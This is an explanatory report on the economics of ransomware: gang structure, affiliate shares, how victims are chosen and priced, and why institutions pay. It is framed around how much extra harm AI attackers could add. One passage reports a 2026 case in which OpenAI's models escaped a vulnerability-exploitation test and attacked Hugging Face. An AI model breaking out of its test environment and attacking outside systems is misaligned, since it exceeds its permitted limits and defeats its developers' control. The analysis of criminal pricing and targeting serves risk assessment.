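# Ransomware economics and the supply of easy targets for AI attackers

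## What is ransomware, and how is the trade organised?

Ransomware is malicious software that makes an organisation's data unusable until the victim pays. The word also covers the crime that grew up around it, including a newer form in which criminals steal data and threaten to publish it without locking anything. Attacks can also cause serious harm beyond the financial loss. In May 2021 an attack on Ireland's public health service left some surgeons looking for patients who had already had their operations, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. Victims paid about $820 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis reported in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*.

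### One attack, from entry to payment

The Yanluowang gang's attacks on American companies followed the usual course, described in the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026). Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, first found ways into corporate networks and sold the access to the gang. In such attacks, the buyers extend their control from the first machine to the rest of the network, copy out files, and then encrypt the data so that only the holder of a key can read it.

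The victim's first sign of an attack is often a ransom note on a screen or files that no longer open. The Yanluowang gang demanded cryptocurrency, sometimes worth tens of millions of dollars, in return for restoring the victim's data and promising not to publish the stolen copies. Criminals and police call this combination double extortion. When a victim refused, the gang posted the files on its "leak site", a public web page for that purpose.

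*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes what happens on the victim's side. Most victims call in an incident-response firm, and those that consider paying often also hire a professional negotiator. The negotiator contacts the gang through its payment portal, finds out what the attackers hold, checks whether backups or an existing decryption tool would make payment unnecessary, and bargains over the price. If the client decides to pay, the negotiator buys the cryptocurrency, often through a trading desk that handles large sums away from the public exchanges, and sends it to the gang. The criminals then divide the money. Volkov took a share of each ransom on top of what he earned by selling access, and a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison for his part in dozens of attacks.

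### Who does what, and for what share

Volkov never had to write ransomware because the people who write it are usually not the ones who break into systems. In the most common arrangement, "ransomware as a service", a core group of developers maintains the software, the payment portal and the leak site, and licenses them to affiliates. The affiliates carry out the attacks and usually negotiate with the victim.

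Many affiliates buy access to company networks from initial access brokers like Volkov. A broker collects stolen passwords in bulk or scans the internet for machines with known flaws, tests which of these give access, looks up how large each company is, and sells access to the promising ones. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to data from the firm Darkweb IQ cited by The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

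Once a victim pays, launderers move the ransom through chains of exchanges and through "mixers", services that pool many people's coins to hide who owns which. Europol's *Ransomware groups business structure*, a chart from the European Union's police agency, also lists recruiters, testers, lawyers, a human resources department and negotiators who work for the criminals. At least one negotiator, Angelo Martino, represented victims at an American incident-response company while BlackCat, a large ransomware service, paid him for his clients' confidential bargaining positions (US Department of Justice, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, 2026).

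Martino also became a BlackCat affiliate, with two other cybersecurity professionals. The US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026) states that the three agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left the affiliates roughly $960,000, or $320,000 each.

An 80/20 split is now close to standard, though the range is wide. Some of the figures come from gangs' own terms, and others from researchers who followed payments on the blockchain, the public ledger of Bitcoin transactions. Cable and colleagues followed payments to many gangs, while Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, followed those to Conti, one of the largest. The newest figure is in Europol's assessment of online crime, *IOCTA 2026* (2026).

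| Gang or period | Affiliate's share of the ransom | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware services in general, until shortly before 2023 | about 55% | NCSC and NCA |
| NetWalker | 50–95% | Cable and colleagues |
| Conti | 60–95%, most often 80% | Gray and colleagues |
| LockBit | about 80% | Cable and colleagues |
| BlackCat, 2023 case | 80% | US Department of Justice |
| Qilin, 2025 | 80–85% | Europol |

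The British agencies attribute the developers' shrinking cut to competition. Affiliates can change gangs when they like, and Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Cable and colleagues found that affiliates' share also tended to rise with the size of the payment. Affiliates have to pay their own suppliers, however. Packt's *2019-present*, a chapter in an incident-response handbook, gives a typical division of 20% to the developers, 50% to the affiliate and 10% to the access broker, with the rest going to hired testers and negotiators.

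Conti's row in the table is the least certain. Conti worked more like an ordinary firm, according to some 168,000 internal messages that a Ukrainian researcher leaked after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Using payment addresses from those messages and other records, Gray and colleagues traced $104.4 million of income to Conti and its predecessor Ryuk, against $31.2 million of expenses, mostly salaries. Some staff did not know their employer was criminal. Gray and colleagues interpret the usual 20% share of a Conti ransom as the core group's cut. The NCSC and NCA instead describe attackers on a salary plus commission, with the core group keeping most of the profit, and a 20/80 split in the payment records would look much the same in either case.

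Garg and Dev (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* that criminals split up the work because better defences made attacks harder, and each stage came to need its own specialist. But a chain of independent suppliers is only as reliable as its least reliable member, so Garg and Dev expect criminals to bring stages in-house wherever they can, and expect AI to help them do it. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data for it, but a few gangs already work this way without AI's help. Europol describes "closed" groups, including Cl0p, whose members write their own malware, run much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. It judges these groups more resilient than the rest.

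### How the trade became profitable

The first known ransomware dates from 1989, when Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist, wrote a program that hid the directories on a victim's computer and encrypted the file names. In 2005, attackers used a program called Gpcode to encrypt documents and demand $100 to $200 through e-gold, an early digital currency. Neither program led to much of a trade. The NCSC and NCA date the first workable ransomware business to CryptoLocker, which in 2013 combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency.

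In the mid-2010s, ransomware was still a small business. Attackers mostly emailed the same malware to as many people as possible, locked whichever single device it reached and charged every victim the same price. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) cites an average ransom of $294 in 2015, which later rose to $1,077. In *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018) traced payments to 35 families of ransomware and found a total of $12.8 million between 2013 and mid-2017. That is a minimum, since they could count only payments to addresses they knew of. The meat company JBS alone paid almost as much, $11 million, in June 2021.

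What changed in between? Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argue that the changes were in the business model far more than in the technology. Criminals turned from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. People began to run the attacks by hand, choosing what to steal and how much to ask from each victim. Specialists took over separate parts of the work, and some gangs adopted the structure of a company. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and dependable way to collect. They also built brands, which matter more than one might expect in a criminal trade: a victim who pays is buying a promise from a stranger, and a gang with a name to protect has some reason to keep it. (The promise was not always worth much. When the National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit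 in 2024, it found that the gang had kept the stolen data even of victims who had paid.)

From about 2018 companies got better at preparing for attacks and recovering from them, which weakened the threat to leave files locked. Gangs then turned to double extortion, where they also steal data and threaten to publish it. Backups don't protect against this. The first public leak site appeared in 2019, and by early 2023 Gray and colleagues counted about 80 groups that had run one. Gangs also began reminding victims that privacy laws impose fines for losing personal data, although paying a ransom does not necessarily spare a company the fine. Europol now finds that many victims are more willing to pay to keep their data private than to recover their files.

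*A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) compares payments to 71 older, fixed-price ransomware operations with payments to 16 that ran ransomware as a service. The older operations had earned $5.5 million in total and the services $95.7 million. The data came largely from voluntary reports, and some gangs, especially NetWalker, are probably overrepresented.

However, licensing alone does not explain the gap, and the choice of victim seems to have mattered more. Locky, which dates from 2016, was one of the 16 services but targeted small victims. It took $8.1 million through about 7,000 payment addresses, or just over $1,100 each. NetWalker, which targeted hospitals and other institutions, took $26.7 million through 66 addresses.

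This fits the case that Lyne and MacColl make. They point out that many of the techniques in modern ransomware had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. The code is also cheap. The NCSC and NCA mention one program whose source code sold for as little as $2,000. Cryptocurrency, which is also on Lyne and MacColl's list, fits their case less well, because it is a technology and it is hard to see how a gang could collect a million dollars from a foreign company without it. But criminals did not have to invent it, and they used tools that already existed against richer victims.

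### Criminals with AI, and AI without criminals

Lyne and MacColl argue from this history that criminals innovate when their income falls, and seldom because a new tool has become available. They conclude that gangs will adopt AI gradually and for dull jobs. Leaked chats from the gang Black Basta, whose members discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing messages, fix faulty code and check stolen email addresses, fit this view. Even JADEPUFFER, a 2026 operation that press reports presented as ransomware run by an AI agent, had a human choosing the targets, building the infrastructure and overseeing every stage.

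Both are examples of an AI-enabled attacker, a human criminal who uses AI for some or most of an attack. An autonomous AI carries out the attack without anyone directing the steps, though a person may have launched it and may collect the proceeds. An escaped AI is an autonomous AI that acts outside the control of its developer or operator.

Until recently, escaped AI attackers were hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of their ability to exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers called this the first real-world case of an AI escaping control in the way that researchers had long feared. The immediate consequences were limited,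 but Booth warns that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

How much harm an autonomous or escaped AI could add depends partly on how many easy targets human criminals have left. An easy target is an organisation that is able to pay and that known, cheap methods can breach. Gangs already have every reason to attack these organisations, so an AI might find fewer of them than people often assume, and gangs would have breached some of its victims anyway. If so, an estimate of AI risk that counts every breach an AI could commit as new harm is too high. The relevant figure is the marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what would have happened without the AI. This argument assumes that easy targets are scarce, but Lyne and MacColl call the supply of potential victims "effectively unlimited".

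## How do ransomware gangs choose their victims?

Whether the supply of victims is really unlimited depends on what makes an organisation worth attacking. Being easy to break into is not enough. An attack makes sense for a criminal who wants money only if, on average:

> chance of entry × chance of payment × expected ransom > cost of the attack + expected cost of being caught

The chance of entry is the chance that an attempt gives the attackers control of enough data or machines to demand money. Many attempts fail, for instance because the victim's staff notice the intruders. The chance of payment is the payment rate among similar victims. The expected ransom is the amount a paying victim hands over after bargaining, and an affiliate counts only their own share.

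An attack costs money for software, access and labour, and some of these costs are fixed. The ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 on one commercial network-testing tool, with half going to a legitimate company that secretly bought the licence, according to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site that reviewed the gang's leaked chats. Conti could then use the tool against every later victim. Labour costs recur because people have to repeat much of the work for each victim. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that before AI nearly every stage of an attack needed human judgement.

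A gang's expected loss from being caught is the chance of arrest or disruption multiplied by what it would lose. This can influence whom the gang attacks as well as whether it attacks. Doctoral research by Tom Meurs, reported by Computer Weekly, found that Dutch police disrupted about half of the gangs they went after, and that the gangs that carried on picked fewer and less prominent victims.

Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in five pays, that the average payment is $100,000 and that the affiliate keeps 80%. Each completed attack then brings the affiliate $16,000 on average. If only half of break-ins lead to a completed attack, each break-in is worth $8,000 on average. Buying access costs only $439 on average, but several weeks of skilled work could cost a large share of the $8,000.

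The $100,000 comes from a scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), in which the attacker targets companies with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. Larger companies would pay more, but smaller ones may be easier to breach and less likely to involve the police, so the richest victim is not always the best target. This is an assumption of the scenario, not an observation.

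### Access first, choice afterwards

Ransomware gangs mostly find a way in before they choose a victim. They or their suppliers search widely for systems they can get into, then decide which of the organisations they have reached are worth the effort. A spy usually starts with a particular organisation and looks for a way in.

The Conti gang had access to tens of thousands of hacked PCs on an average day, Krebs on Security reports. Conti paid for services that identify who uses an internet address, and used them to find the PCs that seemed to be inside large corporate networks. Other gangs buy access from brokers, who have already searched for victims.

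Such searches mostly turn up ordinary weaknesses. *Ransomware doesn't need AI when simple weaknesses leave the door standing ajar* cites figures from two insurers. Coalition traced 58% of ransomware incidents in 2024 to problems with security appliances at the edge of the network, including stolen passwords for them. At Corvus, weaknesses in VPNs (the gateways staff use to log in from outside) accounted for half of the claims over two months of 2025. These devices can be reached from the internet, so criminals can search for weak ones without knowing who owns them.

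*Black Basta Leak* (2025), an analysis by the threat-intelligence firm KELA, reconstructs one attack by the gang Black Basta from start to finish, using the gang's leaked chats and a criminal forum. On 24 January 2024 a broker auctioned access to the Australian company ZircoDATA, with bids starting at $1,500, and sold it the same day. On 5 February a gang member posted login details for the company in the chat, with a link to its profile on ZoomInfo, a commercial database of companies. KELA thinks the gang was probably the buyer because the message mentioned about 663 PCs, the same number as in the broker's advertisement. Three days later the members were discussing the blog post they would use to threaten the company. They published it on 22 February and claimed to have stolen 395 gigabytes of files.

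The files included 4,000 documents from a Melbourne medical centre, some of them from family violence and sexual support clinics, and 60,000 about students at a polytechnic. Nothing in KELA's account suggests that the gang was looking for either.

Ransomware gangs can make a profit more easily if they find a way in first and choose their victims afterward. An automated search costs little per machine, and the gang already has a foothold when it commits its skilled staff. An attacker set on one particular victim has to pay for every failed attempt until something works.

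The Conti and Black Basta chats suggest that gangs usually choose a particular victim after breaking in. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) instead describes gangs as singling out large organisations and then investing in getting past their defences, which is why it calls this ransomware "targeted". The paper is right that gangs put in effort, since in 2019 intruders spent an average of 43 days inside a network before anyone detected the ransomware, but that effort came after the break-in.

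Attackers sometimes choose a company before they look for a way in. Those who hit the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 got in by having a privileged user's password reset, which is hard to do without first deciding on the company. Gangs can also look for a particular type of victim. Gray and colleagues report that when Conti advertised for criminals who run networks of hacked machines, it wanted plenty of corporate machines, especially in the United States. One member told another that his team "locks" only defence and military companies.

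### How gangs sort the organisations they reach

Much of what outsiders know about how ransomware gangs sort victims comes from leaks. The academic studies of the leaked Conti chats listed in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) cover payments, money laundering, topics of discussion and the gang's structure. It is mainly journalists and security companies who have examined the chats for how the gang chose victims, and they publish selected findings and sometimes contradict each other.

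Revenue seems to matter most. According to Krebs on Security, Conti concentrated on companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue and often set its demand as a percentage of the victim's revenue. In October 2021 a junior member told his manager that the gang urgently needed subscriptions to ZoomInfo and Crunchbase Pro, which list earnings estimates, insurance cover and directors' contact details. In a monthly budget that Gray and colleagues found in the gang's chats, only four of about 80 staff were on the team for research in public sources, which cost $9,000 of the $146,000 total.

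Conti's members had mixed feelings about insurance. Insurers seemed to limit how much the gang could demand, but insured victims usually paid without much argument. One manager wrote, "They have a coverage budget. We just take it and that's it."

The best information about a victim's finances is inside its own network. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a database that was stolen from LockBit and published in May 2025. In several negotiations, affiliates pointed to the victim's insurance contract and said it would cover the ransom. In another, the affiliate cited the victim's bank balance.

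Ryan and colleagues have a simple model of what this reading is worth. Let *x* be the value of the data to the victim. The gang's estimate of *x* follows a lognormal distribution with median *x* and a spread of

σ = *I*₅₀ / (*I*₅₀ + *I*)

where *I* is what the gang spends on research and *I*₅₀ is the amount that cuts the spread in half. With no research σ is 1, and about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.4 and 2.7 times the true value. Spending *I*₅₀, which they set at 2% of the data's value in an example, narrows this to between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The 2% is not a measurement. But the model does capture why a gang would check a company's accounts before naming a price: the first bit of research removes most of the error, and each further bit removes less.

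The consultancy S-RM (2025) found that the ransomware gang Black Basta kept a spreadsheet of victims, probably with financial data, known weaknesses and the status of each attack. KELA found links to the ZoomInfo profiles of at least 368 companies in the gang's leaked chats, which run from September 2023 to September 2024. About 42 of these companies, or 11%, later appeared as confirmed victims, on average 75 days after they were first mentioned.

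eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* counts 380 links and takes them to mean that the gang targeted at least that many companies. Some of the attacks on the other 326 probably failed. Others may have succeeded and ended in an undisclosed payment, and in some cases a member may have looked at the company's revenue and lost interest. So 11% is a minimum for the share of these companies that the gang extorted, and it cannot be used as the chance of entry in the profit condition.

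LockBit's stolen database, which covers December 2024 to April 2025, also shows failed extortion attempts. It has 208 negotiation chats, and in many of them the victim never wrote anything. Castaño and colleagues found 25 different Bitcoin addresses in the chats, of which only 19 had received money, about 6.8 bitcoin in total. LockBit was in a poor state by then, and a healthier gang would presumably do better. The police had broken up its operation the year before, and it had labelled 62 of the 75 accounts on its system "newbie".

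Even a large gang tries to ransom only a small number of the organisations it can reach. Crystal Intelligence (2022) found plans in Conti's chats to ransom 20 to 30 companies, while the gang had access to tens of thousands of PCs. These figures don't give a rejection rate, since one company can own thousands of PCs and many of the machines must have belonged to private individuals. Gangs choose so few victims partly because they have limited staff and partly because few hacked machines lead to a company with money.

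The evidence on sectors is much weaker. Health-ISAC (2025), a body through which healthcare organisations share warnings, concluded from the Black Basta chats that the gang focused on finance, health and law. eSentire read the same chats and named finance, manufacturing and energy. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* finds no clear pattern among the gang's known victims. Halcyon's *BlackBasta Ransomware Group's Internal Chat Logs Leaked* reports that the gang avoided companies with large revenues and banned attacks in Britain, although KELA places roughly 50 of more than 600 known victims (8%) there. The ban may have come late, or members may have ignored it. On the whole, Black Basta seems to have cared much less about a company's industry than about how much it earned and how easily the gang could break in.

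### What the victim statistics show

Police reports show whom gangs actually hit, beyond the intentions expressed in their chats. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) examines 453 reports made to the Dutch police between January 2019 and July 2022. Excluding attacks on individuals, failed attempts and a few cases with no ransomware left 353 attacks on organisations. Of these, 113 were in wholesale and retail trade, 60 in information technology, 53 in construction, 21 in healthcare and 10 in government. These counts are not adjusted for sector size, and a sector with many companies will have many victims even if gangs choose at random.

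The differences between gangs are more informative:

| Ransomware | Attacks | Victims' median yearly revenue | Average demand | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | 19 | €30.7 million | €6.6 million | 17% |
| LockBit | 16 | €4.6 million | €99,000 | 20% |
| Dharma | 14 | €4.0 million | €19,000 | 50% |
| Sodinokibi | 32 | €3.6 million | €658,000 | 19% |
| Phobos | 32 | €1.1 million | €21,000 | 30% |
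| eCh0raix | 10 | €0.6 million | €750 | 20% |

Conti and eCh0raix could profit in opposite ways. Conti had people work on each victim, so it needed large ransoms to cover its costs. eCh0raix encrypted one kind of storage device, left a note with a fixed price and did little else, so even €750 from one victim in five could be profitable. Both samples are small, and Conti's 17% payment rate represents about three payments.

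Meurs and colleagues then looked at what predicts the size of the demand and whether the victim pays. Demands were higher when the attackers had stolen data or used ransomware as a service, and when the victim had insurance. The evidence that revenue and sector raised the demand was weaker, and neither predicted whether the victim paid. If that is right, a gang that sorts victims by revenue gains from larger ransoms rather than a better chance of being paid. The result is somewhat uncertain because the demand was missing from more than half of the reports and the researchers had to estimate it statistically. Victims who go to the police may also differ from those who don't.

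To estimate how often Dutch organisations fall victim to ransomware, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. They matched victims by name across police reports, the files of a large incident-response firm and gangs' leak sites. The fewer names these lists share, the more attacks are probably missing from all of them. The three lists held 477 different attacks between 2019 and 2022. The researchers estimate totals of 138 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees and 219 on those with 51 to 250, for yearly risks of 1.3% and 0.6%. They also estimate about 2,700 attacks on small companies but consider that number unreliable.

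A survey by the Dutch statistics office gives higher rates for large companies, 4.0% in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, and for medium-sized companies, 2.3% and 1.4%. Meurs and colleagues say the survey agrees with their estimates, but their range for large companies, 2.1% to 4.7%, appears to cover unrecorded attacks over all four years, while the survey's rates are for single years. The survey may also include failed attempts and companies affected by attacks on their suppliers. Probably between 1% and 4% of large Dutch companies were attacked each year, and the risk for medium-sized companies was about half that.

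Leak sites miss most attacks. In the same data, they listed 19 of the estimated 138 attacks on large companies, or one in seven, and 21 of the 219 on medium-sized ones, or one in ten. Victims that pay are usually not listed, and a gang may leave out small companies because they do nothing for its reputation. Counts from leak sites therefore understate the number of attacks and make the typical victim look bigger than it is. Anything built on these counts has the same problem, including the model in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025), which uses the revenue and staff numbers of more than 10,000 listed victims to predict future ones.

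*STINER* (2026) gives more recent figures, taken from posts on X about the gang Medusa in the first quarter of 2025. Medusa publishes its demands to increase the pressure on victims. The median demand was $320,000 and the highest was $4 million, which suggests that the victims were more often mid-sized companies than giants. Healthcare and construction had the most victims, followed by public bodies and education. These figures are demands, not payments, so they show how rich Medusa thought its victims were.

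### Why most insecure organisations escape attack

A yearly risk of a few per cent is low given how badly many companies protect themselves. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication. If attackers needed only a weakness, far more companies would have become victims.

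Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley has the best-known explanation. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that criminals who want money from a population of two billion internet users need attacks that are profitable, because their gains are finite and their costs are not zero. Many technically possible attacks are unprofitable. He therefore rejects, for these criminals, the traditional assumption among security experts that a defender must block every possible attack because the attacker will find the weakest point.

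*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Anyone who learns the name can empty the account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost an attacker far more than the few accounts with such passwords are worth, so the customer is usually safe.

The difficulty for ransomware gangs is finding the few victims worth attacking. Suppose a share *d* of a population is worth attacking, checking one member costs *c*, and a good victim brings a profit of *G* before search costs. A gang has to check 1/*d* members on average to find a good victim, so the search pays only if *d* × *G* is greater than *c*. If *G* is $10,000 and *c* is $5, the search pays when one member in 1,000 is a good victim, because finding one costs $5,000. If only one in 10,000 is, the search costs $50,000 and the gang gives up, even though the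 good victims are as easy to breach as before.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which Herley wrote mainly about individuals, argues that a criminal who spends effort on each victim needs victims' wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. Companies fit both conditions better than individuals do. A ZoomInfo subscription makes their revenue visible for a small sum, which lowers the attacker's cost, *c*, and revenue is very unevenly spread among them. Extortion also raises the gain, *G*, because the criminal doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen data when its owner will pay to get it back. This may be why gangs moved to companies while most people with bad passwords still come to no harm.

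On Herley's account, an insecure company may have gone unattacked because an attack would never earn enough to justify the work, or because no gang has yet tried an attack that would. Only companies of the second kind are easy targets, and statistics on insecure companies do not separate them from the first.

### Countries and hospitals

Gangs with Russian-speaking members tend to spare Russia and its neighbours. WatchGuard knows of no Black Basta victims in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The person who leaked Black Basta's chats said they did so because the gang had attacked Russian banks, but analysts quoted in Communications of the ACM found no evidence of such attacks.

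LockBit's database contains two cases in which affiliates broke the rule, one involving a Russian organisation and the other a Russian-speaking victim. Both times, the affiliate referred the matter to LockBit's administrator, who blamed an infiltrator and offered a free decryption tool, which the victims complained did not work. The profit condition plausibly explains this. Police in Russia, unlike police in Ohio, can arrest a criminal who lives in Russia, so attacking a Russian victim carries a much higher expected penalty.

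Gangs' claimed restraint towards hospitals is far less reliable. Conti had a policy against attacking healthcare, and Gray and colleagues quote a manager reminding a man called Pin of it. Pin defended his attack on a sports treatment centre by saying that it had insurance and no resuscitation unit. Yet Conti also attacked Ireland's public health service. LockBit told an interviewer that it disapproved of attacks on medical institutions. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, President Biden threatened action and several criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements. REvil, another large gang, announced only after this that it would spare healthcare, schools and government, which suggests that it was motivated more by fear of the police than by sympathy for patients.

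Other gangs have shown no such restraint. Black Basta attacked Ascension, an American hospital operator, and healthcare was at the top of Medusa's list in early 2025. The Dutch police files include 21 attacks on healthcare, about 6% of the total. That share doesn't show whether any gangs held back, because the number of healthcare organisations they could have breached is unknown.

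## Why do institutions pay, and how much?

When a gang has locked a hospital's records, the hospital can pay for the key or rebuild its systems without it. It has already lost days of work either way, so those losses should not affect the decision. In financial terms, paying makes sense only if the ransom is smaller than the further losses it is likely to prevent. Economists call the most a victim would pay its willingness to pay. For an institution that weighs the costs carefully, this is roughly:

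> chance that the key works × savings from a faster recovery
> + drop in the chance of a leak × cost of a leak
> − other costs of paying

The second line counts only a drop in the chance of a leak because a gang may publish the data even after a payment, or may never publish it even if the victim refuses to pay. The other costs include fees for lawyers and negotiators and the risks of breaking sanctions law and being attacked again. Experts told The Record that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, because criminals then know that they pay.

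### One hospital supplier's choice

In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides pathology services such as blood tests to London hospitals. They stole patient data and left its computer systems unusable. According to the ministerial statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025), the attack disrupted five NHS trusts, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death.

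An organisation in that position might reason as follows (the figures are invented). Disruption costs it £1 million a week. Recovery takes 12 weeks without the key and eight weeks with it, since staff still have to clean every machine. If the key has an 80% chance of working, it is worth 0.8 × 4 × £1 million, or £3.2 million. A leak of patient records would cost £5 million, and paying makes a leak 20 percentage points less likely, which is worth another £1 million. Fees and legal risk reduce the total by £200,000. The organisation should therefore pay up to £4 million, even though refusing would mean £12 million of disruption.

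A victim may be willing to pay much less than the total damage, because a ransom prevents only part of it. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. MGM would have had some of those losses even if it had paid, so they do not make the refusal a mistake.

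The calculation for the hospital supplier also leaves out harm to patients. If the supplier adds £2 million a week for the harm from delayed treatment, the key is worth £9.6 million and the most the supplier should pay rises to £10.4 million. City councils have a similar problem when residents depend on their services. How much a public institution will pay therefore depends partly on how much its managers count losses that don't appear in its accounts.

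### How a gang sets its price

The gang would like to charge each victim the most that victim will pay, but it has to guess the amount. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) represents each victim's willingness to pay as a single figure, *v*. The victim pays if the demand, *p*, is no higher than *v*. This figure reflects the victim's trust in the criminals and any principled objection to paying, as well as the value of the data. Someone who values their files at $1,000 but expects the criminals to cheat may have a *v* of zero.

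The gang's profit is then:

> Π = Σ (*pᵢ* − *c*) × 1ᵢ − *F*

Here *pᵢ* is the ransom asked of victim *i*, *c* is the cost of handling a payment, and *F* is the fixed cost of the operation. The term 1ᵢ equals one if victim *i* pays and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all victims.

Suppose that three victims would pay at most $100,000, $300,000 and $400,000, and that handling costs nothing. If the gang has to ask all three for the same amount, it has three sensible choices:

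| Ransom asked of everyone | Victims who pay | Gang's income |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | 2 | $600,000 |
| $400,000 | 1 | $400,000 |

The best single price is $300,000. At that price the poorest victim refuses, and the richest pays $100,000 less than it would have. A gang that knew the most each victim would pay could charge each one that amount and earn $800,000 from the same three break-ins, a third more than with a single price. This is why gangs pay for company databases and look for bank balances and insurance policies in stolen files.

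A gang that charges every victim the same price should expect many refusals. If victims' willingness to pay is spread evenly between zero and $1 million, the most profitable price is $500,000, and half of them refuse. Any handling cost raises that price a little, so more than half refuse. A low payment rate may therefore mean either that the trade is failing or that gangs are asking for a lot and earning enough from the victims who agree.

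Gangs could find the most profitable price by trial and error, keeping a new price only if it raises profit. In an example from Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 40% of victims pay a ransom of $300, and each payment costs $10 to handle, so the gang makes $11,600 per 100 victims. Raising the ransom to $350 would reduce that to $10,200 if 30% still paid, but increase it to $11,900 if 35% did. In 2017 Hernandez-Castro and colleagues had no evidence that any gang was experimenting like this, and they thought that fully individual prices were a long way off. Gangs such as Conti, which set its demands as a percentage of revenue, have since come much closer to individual pricing.

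If gangs could set individual prices accurately, though, almost every victim would pay, but most now refuse. Gangs must often overestimate what victims will pay, or attack victims who would pay little or nothing. Some evidence suggests that victims are more likely to pay when demands are lower. In the Dutch police data, Dharma's victims paid much more often than Conti's, who faced far larger demands. Coveware, which advises victims and negotiates for them, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that the gang Akira generally makes low demands and has an above-average payment rate. But these gangs also attack different kinds of victims, so the comparison does not show how many of Conti's victims would have paid a smaller sum.

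The first demand is often negotiable. The security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit in the previous year, and 51% of the organisations that paid had negotiated the price down (*The State of Ransomware 2026*, 2026). The median payment ($769,000) was higher than the median demand ($698,000), probably because the two medians cover different groups. Every victim may receive a demand but only some pay, and those who pay may have faced larger demands.

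Each day that staff spend restoring systems reduces the value of the decryption key, so a victim that can recover without it gains by stalling negotiations. This gives gangs a reason to set deadlines and add pressure. The incident-response firm Arete told the blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis that some gangs had reacted to falling payments by contacting victims' employees and customers.

### What backups and insurance change

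Backups reduce the value of the key. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, model this with organisations that choose how much to spend on backups and an attacker that chooses how hard to attack and how much to ask. A victim pays if

> *r* ≤ *L* / *b*

where *r* is the ransom, *L* is the cost of permanently losing data and *b* is the backup effort, which can be read as how often the organisation makes copies. If *L* is $1.2 million for an organisation that backs up once a year, it would pay up to that amount. With monthly backups it would lose about a twelfth as much data and pay at most $100,000.

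Laszka and colleagues include the cost of downtime in their model, but it cancels out of this condition because they assume it is the same whether or not the victim pays. That assumption is hard to accept for a hospital, since a working key may bring systems back weeks earlier. Even an organisation with perfect backups may need a long time to restore thousands of machines. The model therefore explains why backups lower ransoms better than it explains why organisations with backups still pay.

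It also finds that when ransoms are low, organisations choose the same backups as they would if ransomware did not exist, because paying an occasional ransom is cheaper than preparing for attacks. When ransoms are high, they take the risk of an attack into account and back up more. A gang that raises its ransoms therefore gives future victims a reason to protect themselves.

Backups can protect organisations that don't have them. If enough organisations back up well, the remaining ransoms no longer cover an attacker's fixed costs, and it gives up. But an organisation has no reason to count this benefit to others when it decides how much to spend on its own backups. Laszka and colleagues also assume that organisations give too little weight to future losses, and both factors push spending on backups below the level that would be best for everyone. The deterrent effect is a result of their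 model and has not been measured in the real world.

In the Sophos survey, 66% of victims recovered from backups. The average cost of recovery rose even as the median payment fell, so refusing to pay is still expensive. Backups also don't prevent attackers from leaking stolen data.

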